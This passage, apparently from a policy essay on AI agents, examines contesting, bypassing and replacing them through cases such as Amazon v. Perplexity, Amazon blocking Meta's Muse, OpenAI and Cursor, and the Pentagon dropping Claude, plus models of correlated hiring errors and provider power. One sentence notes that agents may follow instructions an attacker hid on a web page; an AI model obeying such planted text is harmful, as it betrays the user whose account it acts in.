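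People can also challenge decisions collectively. The Platform Work Directive lets workers' representatives request a review where national law allows it, and the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them. A union that has seen fifty suspended drivers can spot a pattern that none of them could find alone, and it can split the cost of an expert among them. Campaign groups brought similar cases together in this way in the disputes that Pi and colleagues studied. But someone still has to find the people affected, and an employer has no incentive to put rejected applicants in touch with one another.

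Cheaper appeals answer much of the objection when a mistake affects only one person. The woman with another customer's debts on her file knows they aren't hers, and the bank would struggle to discover the mistake without her. Leaving challenges to individuals is much harder to justify when one fault affects many people, because the deployer has all the records and each applicant has only her own. If an applicant shows that the agent misread her job title, the employer can search the log for everyone else it dropped for the same reason. If the employer had a duty to do this, one complaint would get all forty of them a new decision.

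## Can people get what they need without going through the agent?

When a shop's agent wrongly refuses a customer a refund, she may not want to argue with it. If she can phone the shop and have a clerk send the money, the agent's mistake matters much less to her. Most customers can get around an agent if they put in enough time and effort, so it is more useful to ask how hard that is than whether it is possible.

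### The price of a bypass

The price of a bypass is everything extra that a person gives up by taking the other route: her time and money, any delay, and any loss of quality in what she gets. Let b be this price and L the loss that the agent's decision would cause her. If the other route is certain to work, she takes it when:

b < L

Suppose that reaching a clerk takes two and a quarter hours and the customer values her time at $20 an hour, so b is $45. If the agent wrongly refuses her a $60 refund, she phones and ends up $15 better off than if she had accepted the refusal. If the refund is $40, she would spend $45 of time to recover $40, so she gives up. The shop could therefore keep $40,000 by wrongly refusing a thousand $40 refunds, but if it refused a thousand $60 refunds, it would have to pay them all and also pay its clerks to answer the calls. The phone line restrains the agent only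 when the customer's loss is above $45.

The clerk may also uphold the agent's decision. If he grants seven requests in ten, a call about a $60 refund is worth $42 on average, which is less than the call costs, so the customer stops phoning. A clerk who can only read the agent's answer off a screen gives customers no way around the agent, however quickly he picks up.

Bypassing the agent is harder for some people than for others. A nurse who can't use her phone during a shift may have to give up part of a day off, and a customer who speaks the clerk's language badly may need a friend to help. The shop also has a lot of influence over b. If it let the queue grow by an hour, b would rise from $45 to $65, and customers would stop phoning about $60 refunds as well. The shop would also save money on clerks. Unless it fears losing customers, it has little reason to keep the bypass easy to use.

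### Asking for a person

Some laws now require companies to offer a human alternative. An EU directive on financial services sold at a distance (2023/2673), which has applied since June 2026, lets consumers ask for a person when a firm uses online tools such as chatbots and automated advisers. They can do this before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. For example, someone who can't get a chatbot to tell her whether a travel policy covers her heart condition can ask an employee.

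The EU's new consumer credit directive (2023/2225), which has applied since 20 November 2026, also gives a right to human intervention. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can obtain an explanation, give her own view and ask for a review. The right applies even if the processing is only part of the assessment, so the lender can't escape the duty by pointing out that an employee gave the final approval, as it might under the GDPR. This lets the applicant challenge the software's decision, but she can't insist that a person assess her from the start, so she can't avoid the software as the insurance customer can.

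Neither directive sets a maximum waiting time, and a right to reach a person is worth little to someone with a $40 problem if using it takes two hours. Under Spain's customer-service law of December 2025, large companies must let callers ask for a person and should answer 95% of calls within three minutes. A three-minute wait costs the customer in the example only $1, although she may spend much longer explaining her problem. These rules are too new for anyone to know how often people use them, or how often the person who answers decides differently from the software.

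### When the agent is the way round

An agent can help a shopper who wants to avoid a platform's own selection of products. Amazon decides what appears on its search pages, sells advertising there, and has its own shopping agent. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that in May Amazon began showing answers from this agent, Alexa for Shopping, by default when people use its search bar.

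Suppose Amazon's page leads a shopper to running shoes that cost $15 more than an equally good pair further down the list. Finding the cheaper pair by hand would take her an hour, which she values at $20, so she buys the expensive one. With an agent of her own, she might bypass the page with three minutes of instructions, or $1 worth of her time. If Amazon blocks that agent, she again needs an hour to find the cheaper pair.

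She would still be buying from Amazon. Her agent bypasses the search page and the advertisements but needs the shop, so Amazon can refuse the agent.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first big court case about such a refusal concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can log into a user's shopping account and place orders for her. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Its main accusation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), was that Perplexity committed computer fraud by failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports Perplexity's reply that Amazon objected to agents because they "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site.

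On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction barring the assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. The judge thought that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal, as Retail Insight Network reports. It set the order aside on 4 August.

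The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law of 1986. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site but do not contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," in a passage quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users of agents criminally liable.

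Amazon also had to show that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. It argued that the assistant might not pick the best product or price for a customer, but the judges found this argument weak and abstract. Amazon's security concerns didn't convince them either. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026), the judges wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

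This is a narrow victory for users. The judges were estimating, from an early record, who would probably win under two anti-hacking laws. They left open claims based on contract or on other wrongs, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley adds that the result might have differed if Perplexity had controlled the assistant more closely or if its servers had contacted Amazon's directly.

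Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on 18 August, according to FindLaw (2026), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place. Amazon then filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that, in the latest ruling, a judge had trimmed the new complaint but let Amazon's claims about iPhones and iPads proceed. Those claims may depend on how the assistant reaches Amazon from a phone, because the August ruling relied heavily on traffic passing through the user's computer.

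### Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon blocked Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, without needing a court order. It had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had declined. On the evening of 20 September, people who sent Muse to Amazon began to see a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Bishop (2026) first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

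Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would visit, that Muse does not identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, because Meta keeps them in secure storage that Muse can use without reading. Outsiders can't easily check either company's claim about passwords. The complaint about identification is better supported. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity." Meta also lists no name for Muse that Amazon could put in robots.txt, the file that sets out what automated visitors may read on a website.

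An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which ought to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Restaurants have reason to care, because customers may blame them when a courier delivers a cold meal. But Amazon would still pack and ship the shoes itself. Muse could order the wrong pair, which might lead to more returns, but it has fewer chances than a courier to spoil the product.

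The conditions of use are an agreement between Amazon and the shopper, and Meta isn't a party to it. If Amazon enforced them strictly, the shopper could lose her account. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the head of product at the social network X has threatened to ban users who experiment with this kind of automated access. Even occasional bans could make a bypass much more expensive. If a shopper thinks there is a 4% chance of losing an account worth $500 to her, sending her agent costs her another $20 on average, so she is better off overpaying $15 for the shoes.

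Money seems to be part of the dispute. Amazon earns more than $68 billion a year from advertising, and personalised advertisements sway agents less easily than people. AdExchanger's *Amazon Muses On A New Agentic Shopping Policy; Google Offers Some Transparency* (2026) cites a Fortune report that Amazon and Meta are discussing a deal to let Muse in, and that the talks hinge on search results and advertisements. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that outside agents would have to offer "a fair exchange of value." The talks suggest that Amazon thinks the security concerns may be solvable. Those concerns could still be sincere, since a deal could also settle how Muse identifies itself and handles passwords.

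Blocking Muse can also cost Amazon sales. More than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by 21 October, and over a quarter of its active users shopped with it, according to Mark Zuckerberg's figures, cited by Tyagi in *Amazon, Meta Reportedly Discuss Restoring Muse Shopping Bot Access*. Walmart and Best Buy have become Muse partners, so some of those shoppers can easily buy from them instead.

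### Agents that work only for their users

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, think agents could give ordinary people some power against platforms, provided the platforms don't control the agents. They classify intermediaries in three ways. An intermediary may represent one side, as a lawyer does, or go between both sides, as a matchmaker does. It may serve the people it deals with or itself. It may only pass things along or determine what the two sides can do. In their view, today's platforms go between both sides, serve themselves and set the terms for everyone else.

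A platform agent would continue this role with much more knowledge of the user. It could steer her towards the platform's own products, and it would be hard to give up once it had spent years learning her habits. An agent advocate would represent only the user and run on her own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. It could compare offers without exposing her to tracking and deal directly with a seller's agent. Kapoor and colleagues accept that an advocate would still need some service to find sellers, but the advocate could watch that service for unfair treatment more closely than a person would.

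They expect platform agents to win by default, because platforms already have the users, the data and the money. So they call for public access to computing power and to AI models that platforms don't own, for open technical standards, and for regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors. Their argument is about what agents could do, and few agent advocates of this kind exist to test it on.

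Meta runs Muse, and the way people use it can influence the advertisements they see. A shopper who uses Muse to avoid Amazon's advertising is therefore relying on another advertising company. She may get cheaper shoes, because Meta has no reason to protect Amazon's margins, but nothing in the arrangement stops Muse from favouring Meta's partner shops.

### A right to send an agent

Pattison and colleagues want a general presumption in favour of users' agents. If a person is entitled to do something on a website, she should normally be able to do it through an agent she has authorised. In return, agents should identify themselves, and platforms should disclose how they treat agents. A platform could restrict agents only in response to a concrete risk, by the least restrictive means that works, and only if the restriction does more good than harm.

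Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent can generate twenty times as much traffic as a person for the same request. Under these principles, a website could limit how fast agents make requests, but it couldn't ban all agents if a limit were enough. It could also restrict agents to prevent fraud or to protect safety and other people's privacy, but not to protect its competitive position. Pattison and colleagues doubt that lost advertising revenue justifies restrictions either, since people are already allowed to use ad blockers.

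One objection is that platforms can forbid a customer to share her account with a friend, so they should be able to forbid her to share it with an agent. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend gets something he would otherwise have had to pay for, while an AI agent gets no private benefit from what it reads. This is true of the software, but the company that provides it may benefit a great deal. If Meta provided the agent, it could learn what Amazon's customers buy and at what price. Pattison and colleagues would presumably answer that an agent exceeds its authority if it collects data for its provider, as they say about collecting training data. But without some way to check what providers do with the data, Amazon has a reasonable complaint.

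Boulos (2025) makes a more political case in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*. He argues that platforms control so much of daily life that they amount to private governments, and that people need a legal right of access to their data and to the systems they depend on. He doesn't think antitrust law can provide this right, because it deals with abuses by a monopolist, whereas refusing access is common practice across the industry. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which builds tools for AI agents, and is also one of the people behind the proposal by Pattison and colleagues. His employer would gain from the right he proposes, much as Amazon gains from refusing access.

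### The case for letting platforms refuse

Platforms have better arguments for refusing outside agents than the ones Amazon lost with in August. An agent logged into someone's account might follow instructions that an attacker has hidden on a web page. Agents also make fraud harder to detect, since a platform can no longer treat machine-like behaviour as a sign of a stolen account. A bank has a stronger case for refusing them than a shop does, because a customer can return the wrong shoes but may never recover money sent to a fraudster.

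Consent is also a problem, because an agent that reads its user's messages to arrange a dinner also reads what her friends wrote, and they never agreed to that. The user's permission covers only her own affairs, so a social network may be the only party able to protect her friends.

Eric Goldman, who comments on the Ninth Circuit's decision at the end of McCarthy's article, thinks there are no easy answers. Website owners need legal power to keep out attackers, but they will claim more of it than they need. If courts enforced every restriction in a website's terms, people could get into serious legal trouble just for not checking whether they were allowed to visit.

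*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use privileges she already has. She must be able to revoke that authority, and the agent acts in her name and can't do anything she couldn't. Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements to see which would lead people to build useful and safe agents: the platform decides whether to admit agents, the user decides, or the user decides as long as the agent meets a certified standard.

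In a simplified example with invented figures, a company could spend $6 million adapting an agent to a marketplace and earn $10 million in return. If the marketplace can block the finished agent, it can demand half of the $10 million in exchange for access. The company would then receive $5 million for work that cost $6 million. The company foresees this and never starts the work. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

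If users have an unconditional right to delegate, the company keeps all $10 million and builds the agent. But suppose the agent causes $5 million of fraud and extra server costs, which fall on the marketplace and other customers. The company could reduce this harm to $1 million by spending another $1 million on safety, but it has no reason to do so. Certification gives the company a reason, because an agent without the safety work has no protected access.

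| Who decides on access | What the company does | Company's gain ($m) | Harm to others ($m) | Overall gain ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Builds nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User | Builds the agent without the safety work | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| User, if the agent is certified | Builds the agent with the safety work | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Certification is the better option here partly because the safety work is cheap. If it cost $5 million, the company would lose money on a certified agent, so it would build nothing. Platforms also have to invest in things like fraud detection and reliable servers, and they might spend less if agents took away the income that pays for them. Zhang and Xu accept that platform control can be the better choice where the risks to privacy and to other people are large. Their simulations are illustrations and do not estimate the effects of any real dispute.

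Certification is still the most convincing of the three for shopping, because it addresses Amazon's stated complaints without giving Amazon a veto. If the platforms wrote the tests, though, they could regain their veto by making the tests hard to pass. A standard that only Meta and Google could afford to meet would also do little for agent advocates.

### Other people's losses

A bypass that helps one person can harm another. If Muse skips Amazon's advertisements, a small shop that paid to appear at the top of the page may lose orders, while a shop that could never afford to advertise may gain some. Similarly, if customers have their AI assistants phone a shop about every small refund, people who have to make the call themselves wait longer to reach a clerk.

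Other people have no way around the agent. A job applicant who wants to work for a particular employer has to go through its screening agent, unless she knows a manager there. Even that works only if few people do it, because if all four hundred applicants wrote to the manager, he would probably send them back to the agent. A shop that a shopping agent passed over can look for other customers, but it can't contact that shopper directly if it doesn't know she exists. If a woman's friend lets an agent read all his messages, she can keep her own words from it only if she stops writing to him.

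## Who can replace an agent, and does replacing it change anything?

A job applicant who can't avoid an employer's screening agent would still gain if someone replaced it with a better one. Shoppers can change their own assistants and employers can change suppliers, but people who have an agent imposed on them usually need a court, a legislature or a lot of bad publicity to get rid of it.

### What ties people to an agent

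Suppose the shopper has used one assistant for a year. It has stored her shoe size and the fact that she never buys wool, it has her login details for eleven websites, and it can read her calendar. Teaching a new assistant her preferences would take her three hours, and connecting her accounts would take another hour. If her time is worth $20 an hour, switching costs her $80. If the new assistant saved her $5 a month, she would need sixteen months to recover that cost. If she could export the old assistant's memory as a file that the new one could read, and this cut the work to one hour, she would need four months.

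An employer that replaces its agent also has to redo earlier work. Its recruiters have learnt which of the agent's judgments to distrust, and it may have spent months testing the wording of its criteria and checking the results for discrimination. A different model may interpret the same wording differently, so the employer has to repeat the tests. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), gives a similar list for software teams, whose prompts, project rules, tools and tests may work only as long as one supplier's model is available.

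| What ties the customer to the agent | Why moving is costly | What lowers the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The new agent has to learn the user's preferences again | Export in a format that other agents can read |
| Stored credentials | The user has to grant access to each account again | A password store that is separate from the agent |
| Connected services | A connection may work with only one company's agent | Open protocols, which are published standards that any agent can use |
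| Staff habits | People no longer know which errors to look for | Regular use of more than one supplier |
| Tested workflows | The deployer has to repeat its tests | A set of test cases that the deployer owns and can run on any agent |

Some of these remedies have drawbacks. An employer that uses two suppliers pays for two contracts and two sets of tests every month, even if it never leaves either supplier. Memory export depends on the company the user wants to leave. A newcomer would gladly read other companies' files, but the provider with the most users has little reason to produce them. An exported file might also include the shopper's past orders but not the conclusions the old assistant drew from them.

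### Are agents harder to leave than models?

Max von Thun thinks agents will tie people to a company much more tightly than the underlying models do. He directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, he argues that models have become interchangeable for most tasks, so AI companies are looking for another way to keep customers. An agent that knows a person's preferences, has partnerships with her favourite brands and acts through her bank and email accounts is much harder to give up than a chatbot. The largest companies can also bundle agents with products people already use, as Google does with Search and Android and Meta does with WhatsApp and Instagram.

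Some evidence supports the first half of this argument. The economists Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng studied the market for language models in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). According to etailment's summary of their findings, the supply of commercial models is growing strongly, prices are falling steeply, and no single model dominates every use.

A market with many suppliers doesn't necessarily have many customers moving between them, though. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) looked at OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one service. Developers adopted new models quickly, but which models they used less as a result varied. Anthropic's Sonnet models mostly took business from one another rather than from other companies' models. Two of Google's Gemini models attracted new demand without obviously reducing demand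 for others. A developer who upgrades from one Sonnet model to the next stays with the same supplier, so rapid adoption is only limited evidence that switching suppliers is easy. OpenRouter's users have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, and the study warns that it covers only one marketplace.

This evidence concerns models, so it doesn't contradict von Thun's prediction about agents. etailment also points out that the cost of changing models rises as companies fit their processes, data and applications to one of them. Von Thun's prediction is plausible, but his article gives no figures on how many people have tried to leave an agent or what it cost them, and he accepts that the market for agents is still competitive. He is probably right if the provider keeps the agent's memory and connections, but if users keep them, changing agents could become almost as easy as changing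 models. For this reason, von Thun wants governments to require interoperability. He also wants competition rules against companies that favour their own agents.

### When a supplier withdraws

A customer may have to replace a supplier it was happy with. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the AI coding tool Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the last day in its notice, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. It said it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Twitter and xAI, which now belong to SpaceX, had broken agreements with OpenAI. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners.

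*OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (Tom's Guide, 2026) lists three ways for Cursor's users to prepare. They could buy access from OpenAI directly and connect it to Cursor, although this wouldn't work for autocomplete, background agents and several other features. They could also install OpenAI's own coding agent inside Cursor, or switch to one of the other companies' models that Cursor already offered. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share at about 5%. Tom's Guide describes this as a share of model traffic, while Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) describes it as a share of customers. Anthropic promised more computing capacity for its models in Cursor.

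OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended that access without setting a new end date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, and that OpenAI has stronger protections over how people use its models and their outputs. The companies haven't disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind, though Clubic cites TechCrunch's guess that it wants the revenue before its stock market listing.

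Because the cutoff didn't happen, nobody knows how much it would have disrupted developers' work. Truell's figure suggests that Cursor could have managed, mainly because it already had several suppliers. A developer who had built her routine around OpenAI's models and Cursor's background agents would have had a harder time. OpenAI acknowledged that developers like her were the people most affected, but those developers took no part in deciding to cancel or to continue.

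Providers also routinely withdraw models. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5, o3 and several related models for software developers on 11 December. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that OpenAI won't redirect requests to a newer model, so a program that still requests GPT-5 after that date will get an error. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data will stop working on the same day. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for the text a customer sends and two and a half times as much for the text the model returns, although a cheaper model may be good enough for simple work.

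A shutdown like this affects people who have never heard of the model. Suppose an employer's agent ran on GPT-5 when it rejected an applicant in November, and she complains in January. The employer can no longer correct the misread job title and run the same model again to see whether the error mattered. It can run the new model instead, but that would show how the new model assesses her CV, not why the old one rejected her. An employer that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can avoid this problem by keeping a copy.

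### When a customer throws its supplier out

The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows what replacing an AI model can involve when a customer is determined to do it. Anthropic's Claude was the first model the department approved for its classified networks. In early 2026, their contract negotiations broke down. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude after a six-month phase-out.

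In March, replacing Claude at the Pentagon looked difficult. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes a contractor's chief executive who estimated that certifying a replacement system could take twelve to eighteen months. One official said that staff had gone back to searching large datasets with Excel. A contractor complained that xAI's model Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, and some users delayed switching because they expected the dispute to end. Palantir, whose Maven software helps the military analyse intelligence and select targets, had built prompts and workflows with Claude. A source in CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* said the company would have to rebuild parts of Maven.

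The change seems to have gone faster than the contractor feared. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported a fast-tracked migration. A month later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar has an interest in saying so, because Palantir sells the software that had to change. The people who complained in March had interests too, since many of them liked Claude and didn't want to lose it. Even if Sankar is right, a hospital or a school with the same dependence would probably take longer, because the Pentagon could order its staff to switch and hurry the work along.

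The courts have distinguished the department's freedom to change suppliers from its power to punish one. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down a supply chain risk designation under one statute as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" but wrote that it had gone much further. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, under a different statute, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

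Part of the dispute was over how much control a provider keeps after a customer installs its model. According to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was in use. The appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates that changed it. By that reasoning, almost any outside provider has some power over its customers' decisions, and changing providers only changes who holds that power. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, and two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree.

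### Removing an agent that someone else chose

The Pentagon's choice of supplier also affects people outside the dispute. If a new supplier accepts a surveillance use that Anthropic refused, the people the military might then watch lose a safeguard, and their consent isn't required. They could challenge the surveillance if it broke the law, or vote for politicians who would forbid it, but they can't cancel the contract.

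People in her position sometimes get a system removed, as the British students did with the A-level algorithm, but it helps if the institution has an easy alternative. A company that has dismissed its recruiters and closed its old application system has none, so its agent becomes harder to remove the longer it stays in place. People who want the power to remove an agent are therefore better off asking for it before the company installs one, for instance through a union agreement that requires the employer to keep a working manual process.

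Removing an agent may also leave its rule in place. If a campaign persuades an employer to drop its screening agent, the recruiters who take over may follow the same instruction to reject anyone with a gap in their CV. They would then reject a mother who took a year off, just as the agent did. She needs the employer to change the rule, which it could have done without replacing the agent.

### Five employers and the same mistake

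Suppose that five employers each use an agent that wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants, and that a good applicant applies to all five. If the errors are independent, a mistake by one agent makes a mistake by the next no more likely. The probability that all five reject her is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or 0.032%

If the five agents make identical errors, anyone whom the first rejects is also rejected by the other four, so the probability is 20%. What matters is how many of the five make errors of their own:

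| Agents whose errors are independent of each other | Good applicants shut out of all five jobs | Out of 10,000 good applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.032% | about 3 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 16 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 80 |
| 2 | 4% | 400 |
| 1 (all five agents make the same errors) | 20% | 2,000 |

The total number of mistakes is the same in every row, with good applicants averaging one wrongful rejection in five applications. When the errors are independent, most good applicants rejected by one employer are accepted by another, but when the errors are identical, one in five is rejected by every employer and the rest by none.

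Suppose all five employers use the same agent, which wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants, and one employer replaces it with an agent that has the same error rate but makes its errors independently. The share of good applicants rejected by all five falls from 20% to 4%. The employer that switched still rejects one good applicant in five, so it has gained nothing and has no reason to pay for the switch for the applicants' sake. If it had switched to a differently named product that ran on the same model, the applicants might have gained nothing either.

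Replacing agents can leave applicants worse off even when every employer makes fewer errors. If five employers have independent agents that each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and all five switch to one product that wrongly rejects 10%, each employer halves its errors. But the same 10% of good applicants are now rejected for all five jobs, about three hundred times as many as before.

Real agents fall somewhere between identical and independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a labour market in which firms screen CVs with the same model or with different ones. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reports that some applicants were rejected by every model, even though the models differed.

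Bone and colleagues tested ten models from ten organisations, including Google, IBM, Alibaba and Mistral. They gave each model a job advertisement and two candidates' profiles and asked it to choose one candidate to interview. They wrote ten such comparisons for each of 76 occupations and made eight versions of each comparison. The versions differed only in one candidate's name and graduation year, which were changed to suggest a different race, gender or age. Each model judged every version twenty times. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time.

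The full test covered two versions of each model. The base version has only learnt to predict text, while the post-trained version has had further training to make it more useful and is the kind an employer would normally use. The base models systemically excluded 5.6% of candidates, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%. For comparison, if ten models each chose between two candidates by tossing a coin, at least nine would reject a given candidate about 1% of the time. If the models always agreed, all ten would reject about half the candidates, because each comparison has a loser.

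These rejections are not necessarily errors. Post-training made the models give more weight to candidates' skills, degrees and past job titles, and Bone and colleagues attribute most of the increase to this. If ten models all rank the candidate whose experience fits the job higher, the rejected candidate has no grounds for complaint against any of them. The 17.3% therefore can't simply replace the 20% in the example of the five employers.

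The differences between groups are harder to defend, because the versions of each profile had the same qualifications. Systemic exclusion ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, averaging 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Post-training moved eight of the ten models further against older candidates. Bone and colleagues used intermediate versions of one model to trace the change to the stage at which developers train it on examples of good answers. Many developers use the same public collections of such examples, which may be why models from separate companies lean the same way.

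The experiment used fairly small models that anyone can download, short profiles instead of full CVs, and the same kind of prompt for all ten models. Real employers write their own criteria and hire for different jobs, which should make their agents agree less. But several vendors may build their products on the same commercial model, which would make the agents agree more. The evidence gives good reason to expect shared errors in hiring, but none of these studies measured how often real employers' agents reject the same person, so they provide no estimate of how many applicants those errors exclude.

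Human recruiters share prejudices too, so applicants were never as well protected as the figure of 0.032% suggests. But Kline and colleagues (2022), whom Bone and colleagues cite, found that discrimination against black applicants varied a great deal among large American employers. An applicant who met it at one firm had a fair chance of escaping it at another. If those firms adopt similar agents, applicants could lose that chance even if average discrimination stays the same.

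An audit of a single employer can't detect this, because its agent has the same error rate whether or not other agents share its errors. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard tests across many firms and measure how closely their biases match. Before changing suppliers, an employer could run a similar test by putting last year's applications through both the old agent and the new one. If both reject the same people, recruiters should read a sample of those applications themselves, since the agents may both be right or may both have learnt the same mistake.

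## Does being useful give an agent's provider power?

An employer that can choose between two good screening agents can refuse a price rise from either vendor, however much work the agents save. If only one such agent existed, the employer would probably have to pay the higher price. The agent is equally useful in both cases, so the vendor's extra power in the second must come from the employer's lack of an alternative.

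### The most a provider can charge

Economists measure what a party brings to a deal by its added value, which is the value everyone can create together minus the value they could create without that party. Let V be what everyone creates together, and W what the others could create without the provider. Let x be the provider's share and y the share that everyone else gets. If no group could do better on its own, the provider can't take more than its added value:

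1. x + y = V, because the shares add up to the total.
2. y ≥ W, because otherwise the others would leave the provider out.
3. Therefore x ≤ V − W.

Suppose an agent saves a customer $100 a year. A rival's agent would save her $95, but switching to it would cost her $15. For simplicity, neither agent costs anything to run, and she looks only one year ahead. Without her present provider she would be left with $80, so the provider can charge up to:

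100 − (95 − 15) = $20

Without a rival, W is zero and the provider can charge up to $100. Of the $20, $5 comes from having the better agent and $15 from the trouble of leaving, so the provider could still charge $10 if its agent saved her only $90.

| Situation | Agent saves | Rival would save | Switching costs | Most the provider can charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | $95 | $15 | $20 |
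| Both agents become $100 more useful | $200 | $195 | $15 | $20 |
| The provider improves its own agent | $110 | $95 | $15 | $30 |
| The provider makes leaving harder | $100 | $95 | $25 | $30 |
| The rival disappears | $100 | – | – | $100 |

When both agents become more useful, the customer keeps the whole gain. She would also lose more if the rival disappeared, because the remaining provider could then charge her $200 instead of $100. But usefulness gives a provider power only when the customer lacks alternatives.

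The table also shows why a provider might prefer obstructing a rival to improving its own agent. An improvement worth $10 raises the most it can charge by $10, while getting rid of the rival raises it by $80. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, similarly expect that decisions to work with rival agents or exclude them will affect how the gains are divided. (One of them, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, which has a stake in such decisions.)

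These figures are limits, not predictions. Even a sole provider earns nothing from a customer who refuses to deal, so the two depend on each other, as in Emerson's theory. The price could settle anywhere between zero and $100. The argument also assumes that people know their alternatives and are free to use them. A customer who has never heard of the rival is as dependent on the provider as if the rival didn't exist.

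The calculation also leaves out people who aren't part of the deal, such as the applicants whom a screening agent wrongly rejects.

### What prices, open models and revenue show

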